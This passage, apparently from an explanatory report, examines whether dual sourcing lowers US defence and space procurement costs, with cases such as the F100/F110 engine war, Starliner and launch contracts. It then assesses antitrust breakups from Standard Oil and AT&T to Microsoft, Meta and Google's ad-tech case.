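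Studies also differ over which costs to include. Dominy and colleagues cite a 1990 review in which almost every study had found substantial savings per unit, but none had fully counted the cost of establishing the second source. A later review argued that the savings vanish when those costs are included. But Dominy and colleagues also describe a 1990 study by Flynn and Herrin that deducted start-up costs for 12 Navy programmes and still found savings of at least 16 percent in the best of them. These included the Tomahawk and two classes of ship. Shipyards had bid aggressively for the ships because they had almost no commercial work.

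Boger and colleagues compared earlier estimates of savings for seven programmes with how busy the aerospace industry was at the time. They found that spare capacity might explain much of the variation in savings.

| Programme | Years with two suppliers | Saving or loss (percent) | Industry capacity in use (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 1971–1975 | +26.0 | 63.5 |
| Rockeye bomb | 1972–1973 | +25.5 | 70.9 |
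| Bullpup missile | 1961–1964 | +18.7 | 76.2 |
| Shillelagh missile | 1968–1969 | −4.7 | 87.0 |
| Sparrow AIM-7F missile | 1977–1980 | −25.0 | 81.6 |
| Mark 46 torpedo | 1966–1969 | −30.9 | 91.6 |
| Sidewinder AIM-9D/G missile | 1963–1971 | −71.3 | 82.3 |

The three programmes that saved money were the three that ran when the industry was least busy. This would happen by chance once in 35 times, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven programmes, chosen because they had usable records. A plausible explanation is that firms bid lower when they are short of work. Such a firm might base its bid on a cost of $98,000, which it has an even chance of meeting, and add a 10 percent profit to bid $107,800. If it had plenty of other orders, it might want to be 75 percent sure of covering its costs, which would raise the estimate to $110,000 and the bid to $121,000.

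*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), from Virginia Tech, found losses in all four missile programmes it examined. Its estimates depended heavily on how much each contractor's prices fell as its annual output rose. If a factory's unit costs fall sharply at higher output, splitting the order raises costs by more than the learning curve alone would imply.

Government records don't show whether splitting orders saved money. GAO's *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors, sampled 55 expensive military items and confirmed that 27 had two suppliers in 1981. For 26 of the 27, no one had compared the costs and benefits. The less experienced firm was cheaper for half the items, so such firms can catch up, but the report doesn't show whether the savings covered the cost of helping them.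 GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1989), a piece of testimony, reported that the Defense Department had found 30 dual-source contracts, worth $8.8 billion, on which officials had wrongly concluded that price competition was adequate. Such mistakes matter because the government gives up much of its power to check a contractor's costs when it relies on competition, as Boger and colleagues point out.

*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) provides the strongest evidence that dual sourcing can save money. Lyon assembled production histories averaging 12.5 years for 14 missile systems. A second supplier produced no apparent savings on missiles with simple guidance systems, but on the average complex missile it sped up learning enough to lower unit costs by the seventh year of dual sourcing. This fits Anton and Yao's theory, because firms are less sure of each other's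 costs when the technology is complicated and so find it harder to coordinate. Lyon left open whether the savings covered the cost of transferring the technology.

In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) studied a panel of many missiles and found that dual sourcing significantly reduced procurement costs, after correcting for how buyers chose which programmes to dual-source. Buyers had used dual sourcing more often after the first supplier had quality problems, and where tacit collusion was likely to be difficult. The panel is better evidence than a projection for a single missile, but the savings may not carry over to programmes where collusion is easy.

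### What a buyer should calculate first

A buyer can first calculate how much competition must lower prices for splitting an order to break even. For example, one firm might be able to make 1,000 missiles for $1 billion, while setting up a second would cost $50 million. If both firms start without experience, split the order equally and follow a 90 percent learning curve, production costs rise to $1.11 billion. Competition must then cut prices by 14.5 percent to cover the lost learning and the start-up costs. On an 80 percent curve, the required cut is 24 percent. If the slope is uncertain, the buyer should calculate the required cut for the full range of slopes seen in similar products, because a sole supplier's forecast may be too pessimistic.

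The buyer should then repeat the calculation for a smaller order. If it needs only 500 missiles, the required cut on the 90 percent curve rises from 14.5 to 18 percent, because the same $50 million must be recovered from fewer missiles. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) identifies small, uncertain orders and the cost of qualifying new suppliers as two of the main obstacles to second sourcing in American defence today.

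How large a price cut is plausible depends on how much waste the present supplier has, whether the likely bidders are short of work, and whether the second firm could make most of the order. If the required cut is larger than that, the buyer probably won't save money, but it may still want a second supplier for security. In GAO's 1984 survey, military buying offices thought a cost comparison unnecessary when national defence was the reason for having two suppliers. But they could have used the same calculation to find out how much they were paying for that security, and whether a larger stockpile would have been cheaper.

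## Keeping a second supplier in business: engines, rockets and processors

In 1975, General Electric did not sell the powerful engines used in modern fighters. It later entered the market and was still supplying the US Air Force in 2025, although its rival, Pratt & Whitney, makes the engines for both the F-22 and the F-35. Few second suppliers last that long. Those that do have usually found other customers, and several that failed depended on a single buyer.

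### The fighter-engine competition

Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine powered the twin-engined F-15, and the Air Force planned to use it in the single-engined F-16 too. It was powerful but unreliable. Rapid throttle movements could stall it, and the pilot then had to shut it down and restart it in flight. Pratt said that the engine met its specification and that pilots were flying harder than planned, so the Air Force should pay for the repairs. *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, 2011) reports that by 1979 the Air Force believed Pratt was not trying its hardest. Pratt was the only supplier, and it also earned money from spare parts.

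General Electric offered the F110, an engine derived from the one in the B-1 bomber. Before the contest began, the Defense Department spent over $376 million developing the F110 and $600 million making the F100 a stronger competitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (2009).

In February 1984, the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt. Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, describes how Pratt nearly got nothing. Pratt had made an excellent offer to supply all the engines, but if the Air Force bought even one fewer, Pratt's warranty would cost about three times what officials expected repairs to cost. General Electric's warranty became cheaper as its share of the order fell. Pratt still kept more than half of that year's business because it had already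 received a separate order for 120 engines.

GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either firm. Competition had already produced two good bids for the whole order, so the Air Force was paying extra to have two bidders again the following year. It also wanted protection against stoppages and more capacity for wartime.

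The next year's split was 54 to 46 percent in General Electric's favour. Drewes attributes this partly to a better offer from Pratt and partly to official worries that too much work was going to one company. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reported that by fiscal year 1990 Pratt had won the larger share three years running. Over 1985–1990 as a whole, the two firms split the work 51 to 49 percent.

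The new engines were far more reliable than the original F100. Gansler and colleagues reproduce these figures from a RAND study:

| Measure | Original F100 | General Electric F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls requiring a restart, per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles of use | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
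| Support cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |

Competition was only part of the reason the F100 improved, since the engine also received $600 million and several more years of engineering. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the success to competition together with low technical risk, experienced managers and well-designed contracts. But Drewes reports that, once it had a rival, Pratt offered improvements sooner than the Air Force had been led to expect without one, and at lower unit prices than before.

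The financial saving is much less certain. Gansler and colleagues, who favour dual sourcing, cite a GAO estimate of 21 percent of lifetime costs over the first four years, a programme-office estimate of $2–3 billion, and another study's figure of almost $8 billion for support alone. They concede that inconsistent government accounts make the total unclear. Pratt has said there is no evidence of any saving. Reliability was in any case the main aim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009).

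Large orders made the arrangement affordable. An Air Force official told Congress that he expected to buy 3,000 engines, and that two suppliers would make little sense for 50. Orders from other customers also helped. Within days of the 1984 award, the Navy chose the F110 for its F-14. It could afford the engine only because the Air Force had paid for most of the development. Israel and Turkey soon chose the F110 for their F-16s. Gansler and colleagues doubt that General Electric would have kept its military engine division without the split.

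The annual contests ended in 1994, but both firms kept competing for foreign orders. In 2021, the Air Force chose the F110 for its new F-15EX. In January 2025, it raised the ceiling on each firm's contract to develop a future fighter engine to $3.5 billion.

### The cancelled second engine for the F-35

The F-35 had no separate engine competition, because both of the final aircraft designs used Pratt & Whitney's F135. In 1996, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to develop an alternative, which became the F136, made by General Electric and Rolls-Royce and designed to fit the same aircraft without changes. From the 2007 budget onwards, the Bush and Obama administrations tried to end the programme, but Congress kept paying for it. By 2009, the F136 had cost about $2.5 billion and needed another $1.9–2.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*.

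Three official studies in 2007 estimated the savings that competition would have to produce for the F136 to pay for itself: 10–12 percent according to GAO, 18 percent according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, and about 26 percent according to the Pentagon cost group. GAO's figure was lower mainly because it assumed that competition would make the firms pay for later improvements themselves. The Institute also estimated that earlier engine competitions had saved 11 to 18 percent, so by its own figures the F136 would break even only if savings reached the top of that range. Its 18 percent figure assumed that the firms would also compete for decades of maintenance. If they competed only to sell engines, the required saving was 40 percent, which the Institute called unrealistic.

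Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought the competition would be smaller than its supporters expected. The Navy and Marine Corps wanted only one type of engine because ships have little room for spare parts, and European partners would probably buy the one with Rolls-Royce parts. Only the US Air Force was likely to buy both.

Supporters' better argument was the risk of relying on one engine. By 2035, the F-35 might make up 95 percent of America's manned fighters, and a serious fault in its only engine could ground nearly all of them. Opponents replied that such failures are very rare, and that two designs would bring two sets of faults to fix. The Congressional Research Service concluded that nobody could calculate the probability of such a failure. In 2014, the Pentagon grounded every F-35 for about two weeks after an engine fire, but the fleet was still small.

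The case for the F136 as a way to save money was weak. It was more plausible as insurance, but none of the break-even percentages included the value of avoiding a grounded fleet. Congress stopped the funding in 2011 and the Pentagon ended the programme that April. General Electric and Rolls-Royce funded the work themselves until December, then gave up. They had no production orders and no other aircraft to put the engine in.

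Letts and McGinn write in *To help supply chain challenge, DoD should revive Second Sourcing* that the Air Force later decided to upgrade the F135 instead of paying for a second source, and that its secretary, Frank Kendall, gave cost as the main reason.

### NASA's two spacecraft

In 2014, NASA hired two companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion for up to six flights, according to Space.com's *Boeing's next Starliner spacecraft to fly won't carry NASA astronauts*. SpaceX, a much younger company, received $2.6 billion. Each designed its own capsule, and the two were meant to take turns, but SpaceX's Crew Dragon has been the only option since flights began in 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing Modify Starliner Contract*. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would have had to keep buying seats from Russia.

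Boeing's Starliner finally carried two astronauts in 2024. Several failures in its propulsion system led NASA to bring the capsule home empty, and the astronauts waited more than nine months to return on a Crew Dragon. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In November 2025, NASA cut Boeing's firm order from six flights to four, the first carrying only cargo (NASA, 2025).

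Because the contract has a fixed price, Boeing has borne most of the cost of the delays, which protects NASA's budget but gives Boeing a reason to leave. Boeing had reported losses of about $2 billion by February 2025, according to cislunarspace.cn's *NASA and Boeing Modify Commercial Crew Contract* (2026).

NASA also has a reason to keep Boeing. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said his company would begin retiring its capsule immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours, but the United States had no other way of its own to send crews to the station.

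In September 2026, NASA (2026) announced plans to add crewed Starliner missions and certify a new rocket for the capsule. A cargo flight was due in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). Starliner will not carry astronauts before 2028, and NASA does not know when it will certify the capsule to do so (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*). When NASA cut its Starliner order in 2025, it planned to bring the station down in 2030. On that timetable, if two capsules alternated on two flights a year, Starliner would fly only two or three crewed missions.

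### The military's rockets

In 1998, the US Air Force ordered satellite launches from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin. It expected commercial satellite companies to buy many of the same rockets and help cover the fixed costs. That demand never arrived, and in 2006 the two firms combined their launch businesses in a jointly owned company, United Launch Alliance. The Air Force still had two rocket designs, so a flaw in one would not necessarily ground the other, but it had only one seller. By May 2012, the programme's unit cost was 58 percent above the original projection (Wydler, Chang and Schultz, 2012, *Continuous Competition as an Approach to Maximize Performance*).

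SpaceX ended the monopoly. It had built its business by carrying NASA's cargo and commercial satellites. The Air Force certified its Falcon 9 rocket in 2015, a year after SpaceX sued for the right to compete. In 2020, the military awarded about 60 percent of its next set of launches to United Launch Alliance and 40 percent to SpaceX. United Launch Alliance's new rocket, Vulcan, was years late and wasn't certified until March 2025. Because the Space Force had a second supplier, it was able to move some navigation satellites to Falcon 9 in the meantime.

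The Space Force divided its next set of contracts among three companies in April 2025. It expected to give SpaceX 28 launches worth $5.9 billion, United Launch Alliance 19 worth $5.4 billion, and Blue Origin seven worth $2.4 billion. Measured by launches, the effective number of suppliers is 2.4. But United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Blue Origin's New Glenn both use Blue Origin's BE-4 engine. Counted by engine maker, the effective number is 2.0, and a fault in the BE-4 could ground two of the three companies' rockets.

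### Intel, AMD and IBM

The American armed forces once required chip makers to arrange a second source for the parts they sold, and large commercial buyers did the same. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, released in 1981, it wanted another company to be able to make the chip. In 1982, Intel agreed to exchange technology with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which then made chips to Intel's designs under licence.

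The arrangement ended when Intel no longer needed it. By 1985, when Intel introduced the 386 processor, the personal computer was an established standard and Intel had many customers besides IBM. It decided to be the only maker of the 386 and refused to give AMD the design. AMD began arbitration in 1987 and eventually won. Waiting for the result would have meant missing an entire generation of processors, so AMD developed its own version of the 386, which it started selling in 1991.

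AMD could enter the market late, and without IBM's orders, because computer makers could use its chip with their existing software. AMD and Intel settled their main disputes in 1995. AMD could still make compatible processors but could no longer copy Intel's latest designs. Its first wholly original processor, the K5, was late and slow. AMD then bought NexGen, a small chip designer whose work became the more successful K6. In 2003, AMD introduced a 64-bit version of Intel's instruction set, the basic commands a processor understands, and Intel adopted it the following year.

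AMD remained vulnerable as an independent supplier. It accused Intel of paying computer makers to avoid AMD's chips, and Intel paid $1.25 billion to settle the dispute in 2009. That same year, AMD moved its factories into a separate company because it could no longer afford to keep them up to date. Its products then fell far behind Intel's until a new design, Zen, appeared in 2017. By late 2025, AMD was selling more than a quarter of the server processors that use Intel's instruction set. Intel, the market leader, had come to need help itself, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about a tenth of the company.

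### Why some second suppliers lasted

A separate design helped the surviving suppliers, but it was not enough to keep a supplier in business. The F136 engine was a separate design, yet the program ended within months of losing its subsidy. General Electric, SpaceX and AMD could all sell their designs to other buyers, so they could survive a bad year with one of them. Boeing and Lockheed Martin also had separate rockets, but there were not enough commercial launches to support both, and the companies merged their launch businesses.

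Separate designs may also make firms compete harder. When Pratt and General Electric both built the same General Electric engine for the Navy's F/A-18, they could compete only on price. The Congressional Research Service reports that this competition did not achieve the results of the F-16 engine competition. But each design needs its own spare parts and training, which is why the Navy wanted one engine for the F-35.

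Control of technical data matters most for a supplier that makes someone else's product. Intel could end AMD's role as an official second source by keeping the 386 design to itself. IBM had secured a second manufacturer for the chips it was buying in 1981, but no lasting right to their successors. A buyer that wants a second supplier to make the leader's product therefore needs rights to future versions, ideally before it commits to the first version.

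Steady orders keep a supplier's engineers and factory working, but their effect depends on the supplier. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney bid each year for hundreds of engines, and either could recover from a bad year. Boeing had a contract for six flights and still fell years behind. The Starliner program might have ended long ago if NASA had paid only for successful operational flights, but covering all of Boeing's losses would have given the company less reason to hurry.

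### Fewer defence companies, and attempts to add more

The Pentagon became less willing to pay for second sources after the Cold War. *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy*, by Burnett and Kovacic, describes dual sourcing as the Pentagon's preferred method for buying weapons in the 1980s. Defence spending then fell from 6 percent of national output to about 3 percent by the end of the 1990s, and Letts and McGinn write that the cost of a second source became a major deterrent. Poor quality from badly managed second sources also discouraged officials.

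The government encouraged companies to merge. At a dinner in 1993, later known as the Last Supper, Pentagon leaders told executives that there would not be enough work for them all. The department also helped pay the costs of combining businesses. By its count in 2022, the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. In 1998, however, officials opposed Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman.

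Parts makers merged too. In 1995, six American companies made large numbers of solid rocket motors, which propel most missiles. By 2017, only two remained, Aerojet Rocketdyne and the business that Northrop Grumman later bought. When the war in Ukraine increased demand for missiles, a shortage at either one could delay several missile makers. Lockheed Martin tried to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne but gave up in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued. L3Harris, which competes with fewer of Aerojet's customers, bought the company in 2023.

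The Pentagon is now paying to reverse some of this. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, bought a small rocket-motor firm in 2023, received $14.3 million from the Pentagon in January 2025 to expand production, and opened a factory in Mississippi that August. The company aimed to make 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. The Navy has also paid Anduril, Ursa Major and X-Bow to develop motors for its Standard missiles. Two small companies, CoAspire and Zone 5 Technologies, designed competing versions of a cheap air-launched missile for Ukraine, and the United States approved the sale of 3,350 of these missiles in August 2025.

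These companies have their own designs and, in Anduril's case, plenty of private capital, but they depend almost entirely on sales to governments and to firms that sell to governments. A motor must also pass expensive tests for each missile that uses it, so a new factory cannot simply take over an existing supplier's orders. The department is also supporting the established firms. In January 2026, it announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, which gives the buyer a financial interest in one of the two companies the newcomers must compete with.

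## Breaking up a dominant firm

Building up a second supplier takes years of orders. A breakup creates rivals sooner because each successor starts with facilities, trained staff and customers from the old firm.

American courts rarely break up dominant firms. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, searched case summaries from 1890 to 1996 and found 336 civil monopolisation cases that the government had won or settled. Of these, 95 ended in structural remedies, which change the firm or the industry itself, 172 in behavioural remedies, which restrict what a firm may do, and 69 in compulsory licensing of patents or other know-how. Crandall counted only four or five cases in which a court had restructured a single firm that had become dominant without mergers or conspiracy.

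### How a breakup works

The court first has to decide how to divide the firm. A horizontal breakup gives every successor the same kind of business, so that they can compete with one another. A vertical breakup separates stages of production, as when American courts made five film companies give up their cinemas after 1948. That removed the companies' reason to keep other producers' films out of the best cinemas, though it created no new film-makers. *Breaking Up Firms* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2022) recommends dividing a company along "fault lines", such as the boundaries between its divisions or between businesses it has bought.

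Each successor then needs everything required to run alone, including supplies, patents, managers and its share of the contracts and debts. A refinery that gets no oil wells or pipelines must keep buying from the other successors. The court also has to decide who will own the new firms. It can order a sale to an outside buyer, or have the company give its shareholders stock in each new firm. Giving out stock requires no buyer, but it leaves the same people owning all the successors.

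Successor companies can lose their reason to compete if the same investors own them. Suppose an investor owns a quarter of each of two successors, and a price cut by the first would raise its own profit by $10 million and lower the second's by $15 million. The investor would gain $2.5 million from one holding and lose $3.75 million on the other. If such investors choose the directors, the first company may never cut its price.

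A court can stop the parts from rejoining by forbidding mergers and shared directors, or by barring each successor from another's line of business. Someone must then rule on disputes over these restrictions, which become more common when new technology blurs the boundary between the businesses.

The immediate cost of a breakup may be modest. A study by the consultancy Bain, cited by Kwoka and Valletti, found that some forty companies that split themselves up had one-time costs averaging about 1 percent of revenue. But managers tend to choose splits that are easy to make, and a company fighting a court order has less reason to keep the cost down.

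### Standard Oil, 1911

Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil at its height and about 64 percent by 1911. In May of that year, the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving the group. Its parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, was a holding company whose subsidiaries already had their own managers, plant and sales territories, so it was obvious how to divide the group. The parent had six months to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own stockholders. The usual count is 34 successor companies, though Crandall gives 38.

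After the breakup, John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil's founder, owned about a quarter of each successor, just as he had owned about a quarter of the parent. Some successors had refineries but hardly any crude oil, while others produced or transported crude and had little else to sell, so they kept trading with one another much as before.

After the breakup, the main selling companies had separate regions. Standard of Indiana supplied the Midwest and Standard of California the Pacific coast, so a driver in Chicago still had only one Standard company to buy from. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the gasoline prices of 1915 and found the companies were still keeping to their territories, which it linked to their common shareholders. They competed more during the 1920s, as the shares changed hands and the companies looked for new markets and their own crude. A national measure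 of concentration would have made the breakup look like an immediate success, because one firm with 64 percent of the market adds 0.41 to the concentration index (with shares written as fractions), while eight independent firms with 8 percent each would add only 0.05.

Crandall thinks the breakup of Standard Oil had no discernible effect on prices or output. Standard's strongholds were Pennsylvania and Ohio, and newcomers were already growing quickly on the new oil fields of Texas, Oklahoma and California. Standard's actions against its early rivals in Ohio had not given it control of those fields. The company had lost more than a quarter of its market share before the breakup order, and it would probably have kept losing share without it.

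The evidence of a benefit is better in refining technology. William Burton, a chemist at Standard of Indiana, had found a way to break heavy oil into gasoline under heat and pressure, which roughly doubled the gasoline from each barrel. Headquarters in New York refused to pay for a full-scale plant. After the breakup, Indiana's directors could decide for themselves, and they had the process working by 1913. This is a single example, and headquarters might have changed its mind as more people bought cars. But it shows that separate ownership can help by letting one board take up an idea that another has rejected.

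Several of Standard Oil's successors remained large, separate companies for most of the twentieth century. Standard of New Jersey and Standard of New York, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

### AT&T, 1984

AT&T's Bell System ran about 80 percent of America's local telephone lines, carried nearly all long-distance calls and made most of its own equipment. MCI, a long-distance rival, could reach customers only through local lines, most of which belonged to AT&T. Suppose AT&T earned 10 cents for connecting a long-distance call, and another 5 cents in long-distance profit if it carried the call itself. If a poor connection drove a customer from MCI to AT&T, AT&T would earn an extra 5 cents on each of that customer's calls. A local company with no long-distance business would earn 10 cents either way, so it would gain nothing by giving MCI poor connections.

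The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the two sides agreed in 1982 to separate the local companies from the rest. On 1 January 1984, the 22 local companies became seven regional ones, and AT&T kept long distance, the factories and most of Bell Labs, its research arm. The regional companies jointly owned a smaller research organisation. A new map divided the country into about 160 areas, and the regional companies could carry calls only within an area. Investors received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they held, so the successors had the same owners at first, as at Standard Oil, but no single investor owned enough to control them.

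The settlement also required local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections of the same quality on the same terms, a rule known as equal access. Before this, MCI customers had to dial a local number, an identification code and then the number they wanted, often more than twenty digits. With equal access, they could choose a carrier once and reach it by dialling 1 before the number. Most exchanges offered this by late 1986.

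Brooke Tunstall, in an insider's history quoted by Kwoka and Valletti, concluded that AT&T had managed the split "with no major disruption in the nation's telephone service". Federal Communications Commission figures show AT&T's share of long-distance revenue falling from about 90 percent in 1984 to 65 percent in 1990 and 48 percent in 1996. By 1996 MCI had 20 percent and Sprint had 10, and the effective number of long-distance suppliers had risen from about 1.2 to about 3.5. The settlement had left one company providing local service in each area, and local service stayed close to a monopoly.

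Long-distance prices fell by about 40 percent by the end of the 1980s, only partly because of competition. The FCC also cut the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid to local companies, and replaced much of the lost revenue with a fixed monthly charge on every telephone line. People who made few long-distance calls could therefore end up paying more.

The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19 percent after the breakup, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. The inventions also became more diverse. This suggests that the old AT&T had been discouraging other firms from inventing, although a count of patents is a poor measure of how useful each one was. They have also studied AT&T's 1956 patent decree,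 which made the company license its inventions but did not break it up.

Supervising the regional companies proved harder than splitting up the firm. The companies could not offer long-distance service or make equipment, and they needed the court's permission for each exception. They made 35 to 40 requests a year for the first eight years, according to Crandall, and by 1993 the average pending request had been waiting about four years. An Act of Congress ended the decree in 1996.

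The companies then began to merge. One of the seven, Southwestern Bell (by then called SBC), bought two others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name. It bought another regional company the following year. Two more became part of Verizon, which also bought MCI, and CenturyLink bought the last in 2011. The seven regional companies and the two largest long-distance carriers of the 1980s had become three firms, but by then cable and mobile networks gave many customers another way to make a call. The breakup had kept local and long-distance service under separate owners for about two decades, long enough for customers to benefit from competition.

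### Crandall against Kwoka and Valletti

In *Costly Exercises in Futility* (2003), Crandall examined nine cases closely and concluded that only the AT&T breakup had clearly increased competition and reduced prices. He argued that even this breakup was unnecessary because the FCC could have achieved the same result by requiring equal access for all long-distance carriers. Crandall disclosed that he had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting its own breakup. Kwoka and Valletti count Standard Oil and AT&T as successes and say that examples of disastrous breakups are rare.

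The successors' survival supports Kwoka and Valletti, since neither breakup left behind a set of weak companies. Kwoka and Valletti add that America's hundred largest companies voluntarily made 1,611 divestitures in the 1990s, more than two thirds as many as their acquisitions. These figures show that firms can be divided without ruining them, which Crandall's opponents sometimes have to prove, but they don't show whether customers paid less.

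Crandall has the better case that breaking up Standard Oil had no discernible effect on prices. The company's share was already falling, its successors were slow to compete, and new oil fields explain most of what followed. But he admits that evidence from cases 50 to 90 years old cannot always settle the matter. Failing to detect an effect in poor data does not show that there was none. For AT&T, both sides agree that competition increased but disagree about whether this required a breakup.

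Canada's experience gives some support to Crandall's simpler rule. Canada opened long-distance service to competition in 1992 without breaking up its telephone companies, and the newcomers won a substantial share. But it acted after the American system had shown that equal access could work. In the United States, by Crandall's own account, the FCC had by the mid-1970s lost control of its attempt to admit competitors. It tried to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service, lost in court, and then failed to regulate the connections between carriers. The equal-access rule would have depended on the FCC, and on AT&T's willingness to help firms that were taking its customers. Kwoka and Valletti think a dominant firm will usually evade such a rule, because it understands its own technology much better than the regulator does.

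Equal access probably allowed customers to switch, and the breakup gave the local companies less reason to obstruct it. Nobody knows how much of the benefit the equal-access rule would have produced without the breakup. The evidence on innovation strengthens the case for the breakup, since both the patent study and Burton's process suggest that a single management had been holding back ideas. Crandall wrote before the patent study existed.

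Vertical breakups can also do harm. Crandall found that separating film production from exhibition had no discernible effect on output and may have raised consumer prices. He cites an argument that the two worked better inside one company.

### Microsoft's overturned breakup

On 7 June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software, including Office. Each would have started with a dominant product. The government hoped that the software company, with no Windows sales to protect, would adapt Office to run on competing operating systems, making them more attractive. The plan was meant to weaken the network effect between Windows and the programs written for it.

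The order to break up Microsoft never took effect. In June 2001, an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out the order, because Judge Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had not adequately explained how a breakup would restore competition. The court also gave the case to another judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters. The appeals judges noted that earlier breakups had mostly involved firms formed by mergers, and that Microsoft might be harder to divide. They also wanted clearer evidence that illegal conduct had caused Microsoft's dominance before a court imposed such a drastic remedy.

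The government dropped the idea that September and later settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct. One rule required the company to disclose the protocols that other firms' programs needed to communicate with Windows. Microsoft said it could not do this in three years, then said the same of five, and the court extended the deadline each time. According to Kwoka and Valletti, Microsoft delivered the protocols almost a decade after the order, when they were still not quite complete and no longer mattered much to competition.

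### Meta and Google

The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. The two apps were recent purchases with their own brands, so it was clear where the company could be split. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because its apps now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. He therefore had no reason to decide on a breakup.

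The FTC appealed. Meta told the appeals court that posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). That would weaken the FTC's claim that the apps belong to a separate market for keeping up with friends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged the court to uphold the ruling, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the court to reinstate its case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

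In Google's advertising case, the government did prove an illegal monopoly. Websites use a Google program called DFP to manage their advertising space, and a Google exchange called AdX auctions the space to advertisers. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both kinds of product and tied the two products together. The government then asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the DFP code that picks the auction winner, and sell the rest of DFP if necessary. The Department of Justice (2025) argued that these were Google's "chief weapons" and that removing them would leave it no opportunity to repeat what it had done.

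Brinkema refused all three requests on 2 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". The products were closely integrated, and Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that the judge thought rules could achieve the same result with less disruption. Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestitures for illegal tying, and she objected that the government had not secured a buyer. Montoya finds that last objection unfair, because interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

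Google must instead make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, free software that websites use to offer their ad space to several exchanges at once. AdX must also bid for ad space on websites that use DFP's competitors, and Google's tool for advertisers must not favour Google's own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, though the government had wanted fifteen.

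On 2 October 2026 the two sides filed a 41-page draft judgment, with each side's preferred wording in square brackets wherever they disagreed. The government wanted Google to open the exchange within six months, and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States might wait two years. Brinkema had not signed a judgment when Rijo wrote on 6 October. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory, but in mid-September it was still considering its options.

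The European Commission reached a different conclusion about the same conduct. It has said that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

### Why courts hesitate

A breakup is slow, and the defendant almost always appeals. Bloomberg Law's *Google Judge Signals Concerns Over DOJ-Backed Ad Exchange Sale* (2025) reports that Judge Brinkema said during closing arguments that "time is of the essence" and doubted whether suitable buyers existed. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that she thought rules on conduct could take effect during an appeal, while a forced sale would be harder to enforce. A court would also struggle to reunite a divided company, whereas it can loosen a conduct rule that works badly.

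Judges also fear that the market will change before they finish. The government sued IBM for monopolising computers in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall points out, IBM no longer sold anything it had offered in 1969. In Google's case, Brinkema thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long breakup. Montoya replies that a monopolist's control has kept the market from being disrupted. Delay is an equally good argument against rules, as happened with Microsoft's protocols. Montoya estimates that once enforcement is set up, the new rules will have about five years to end Google's monopoly.

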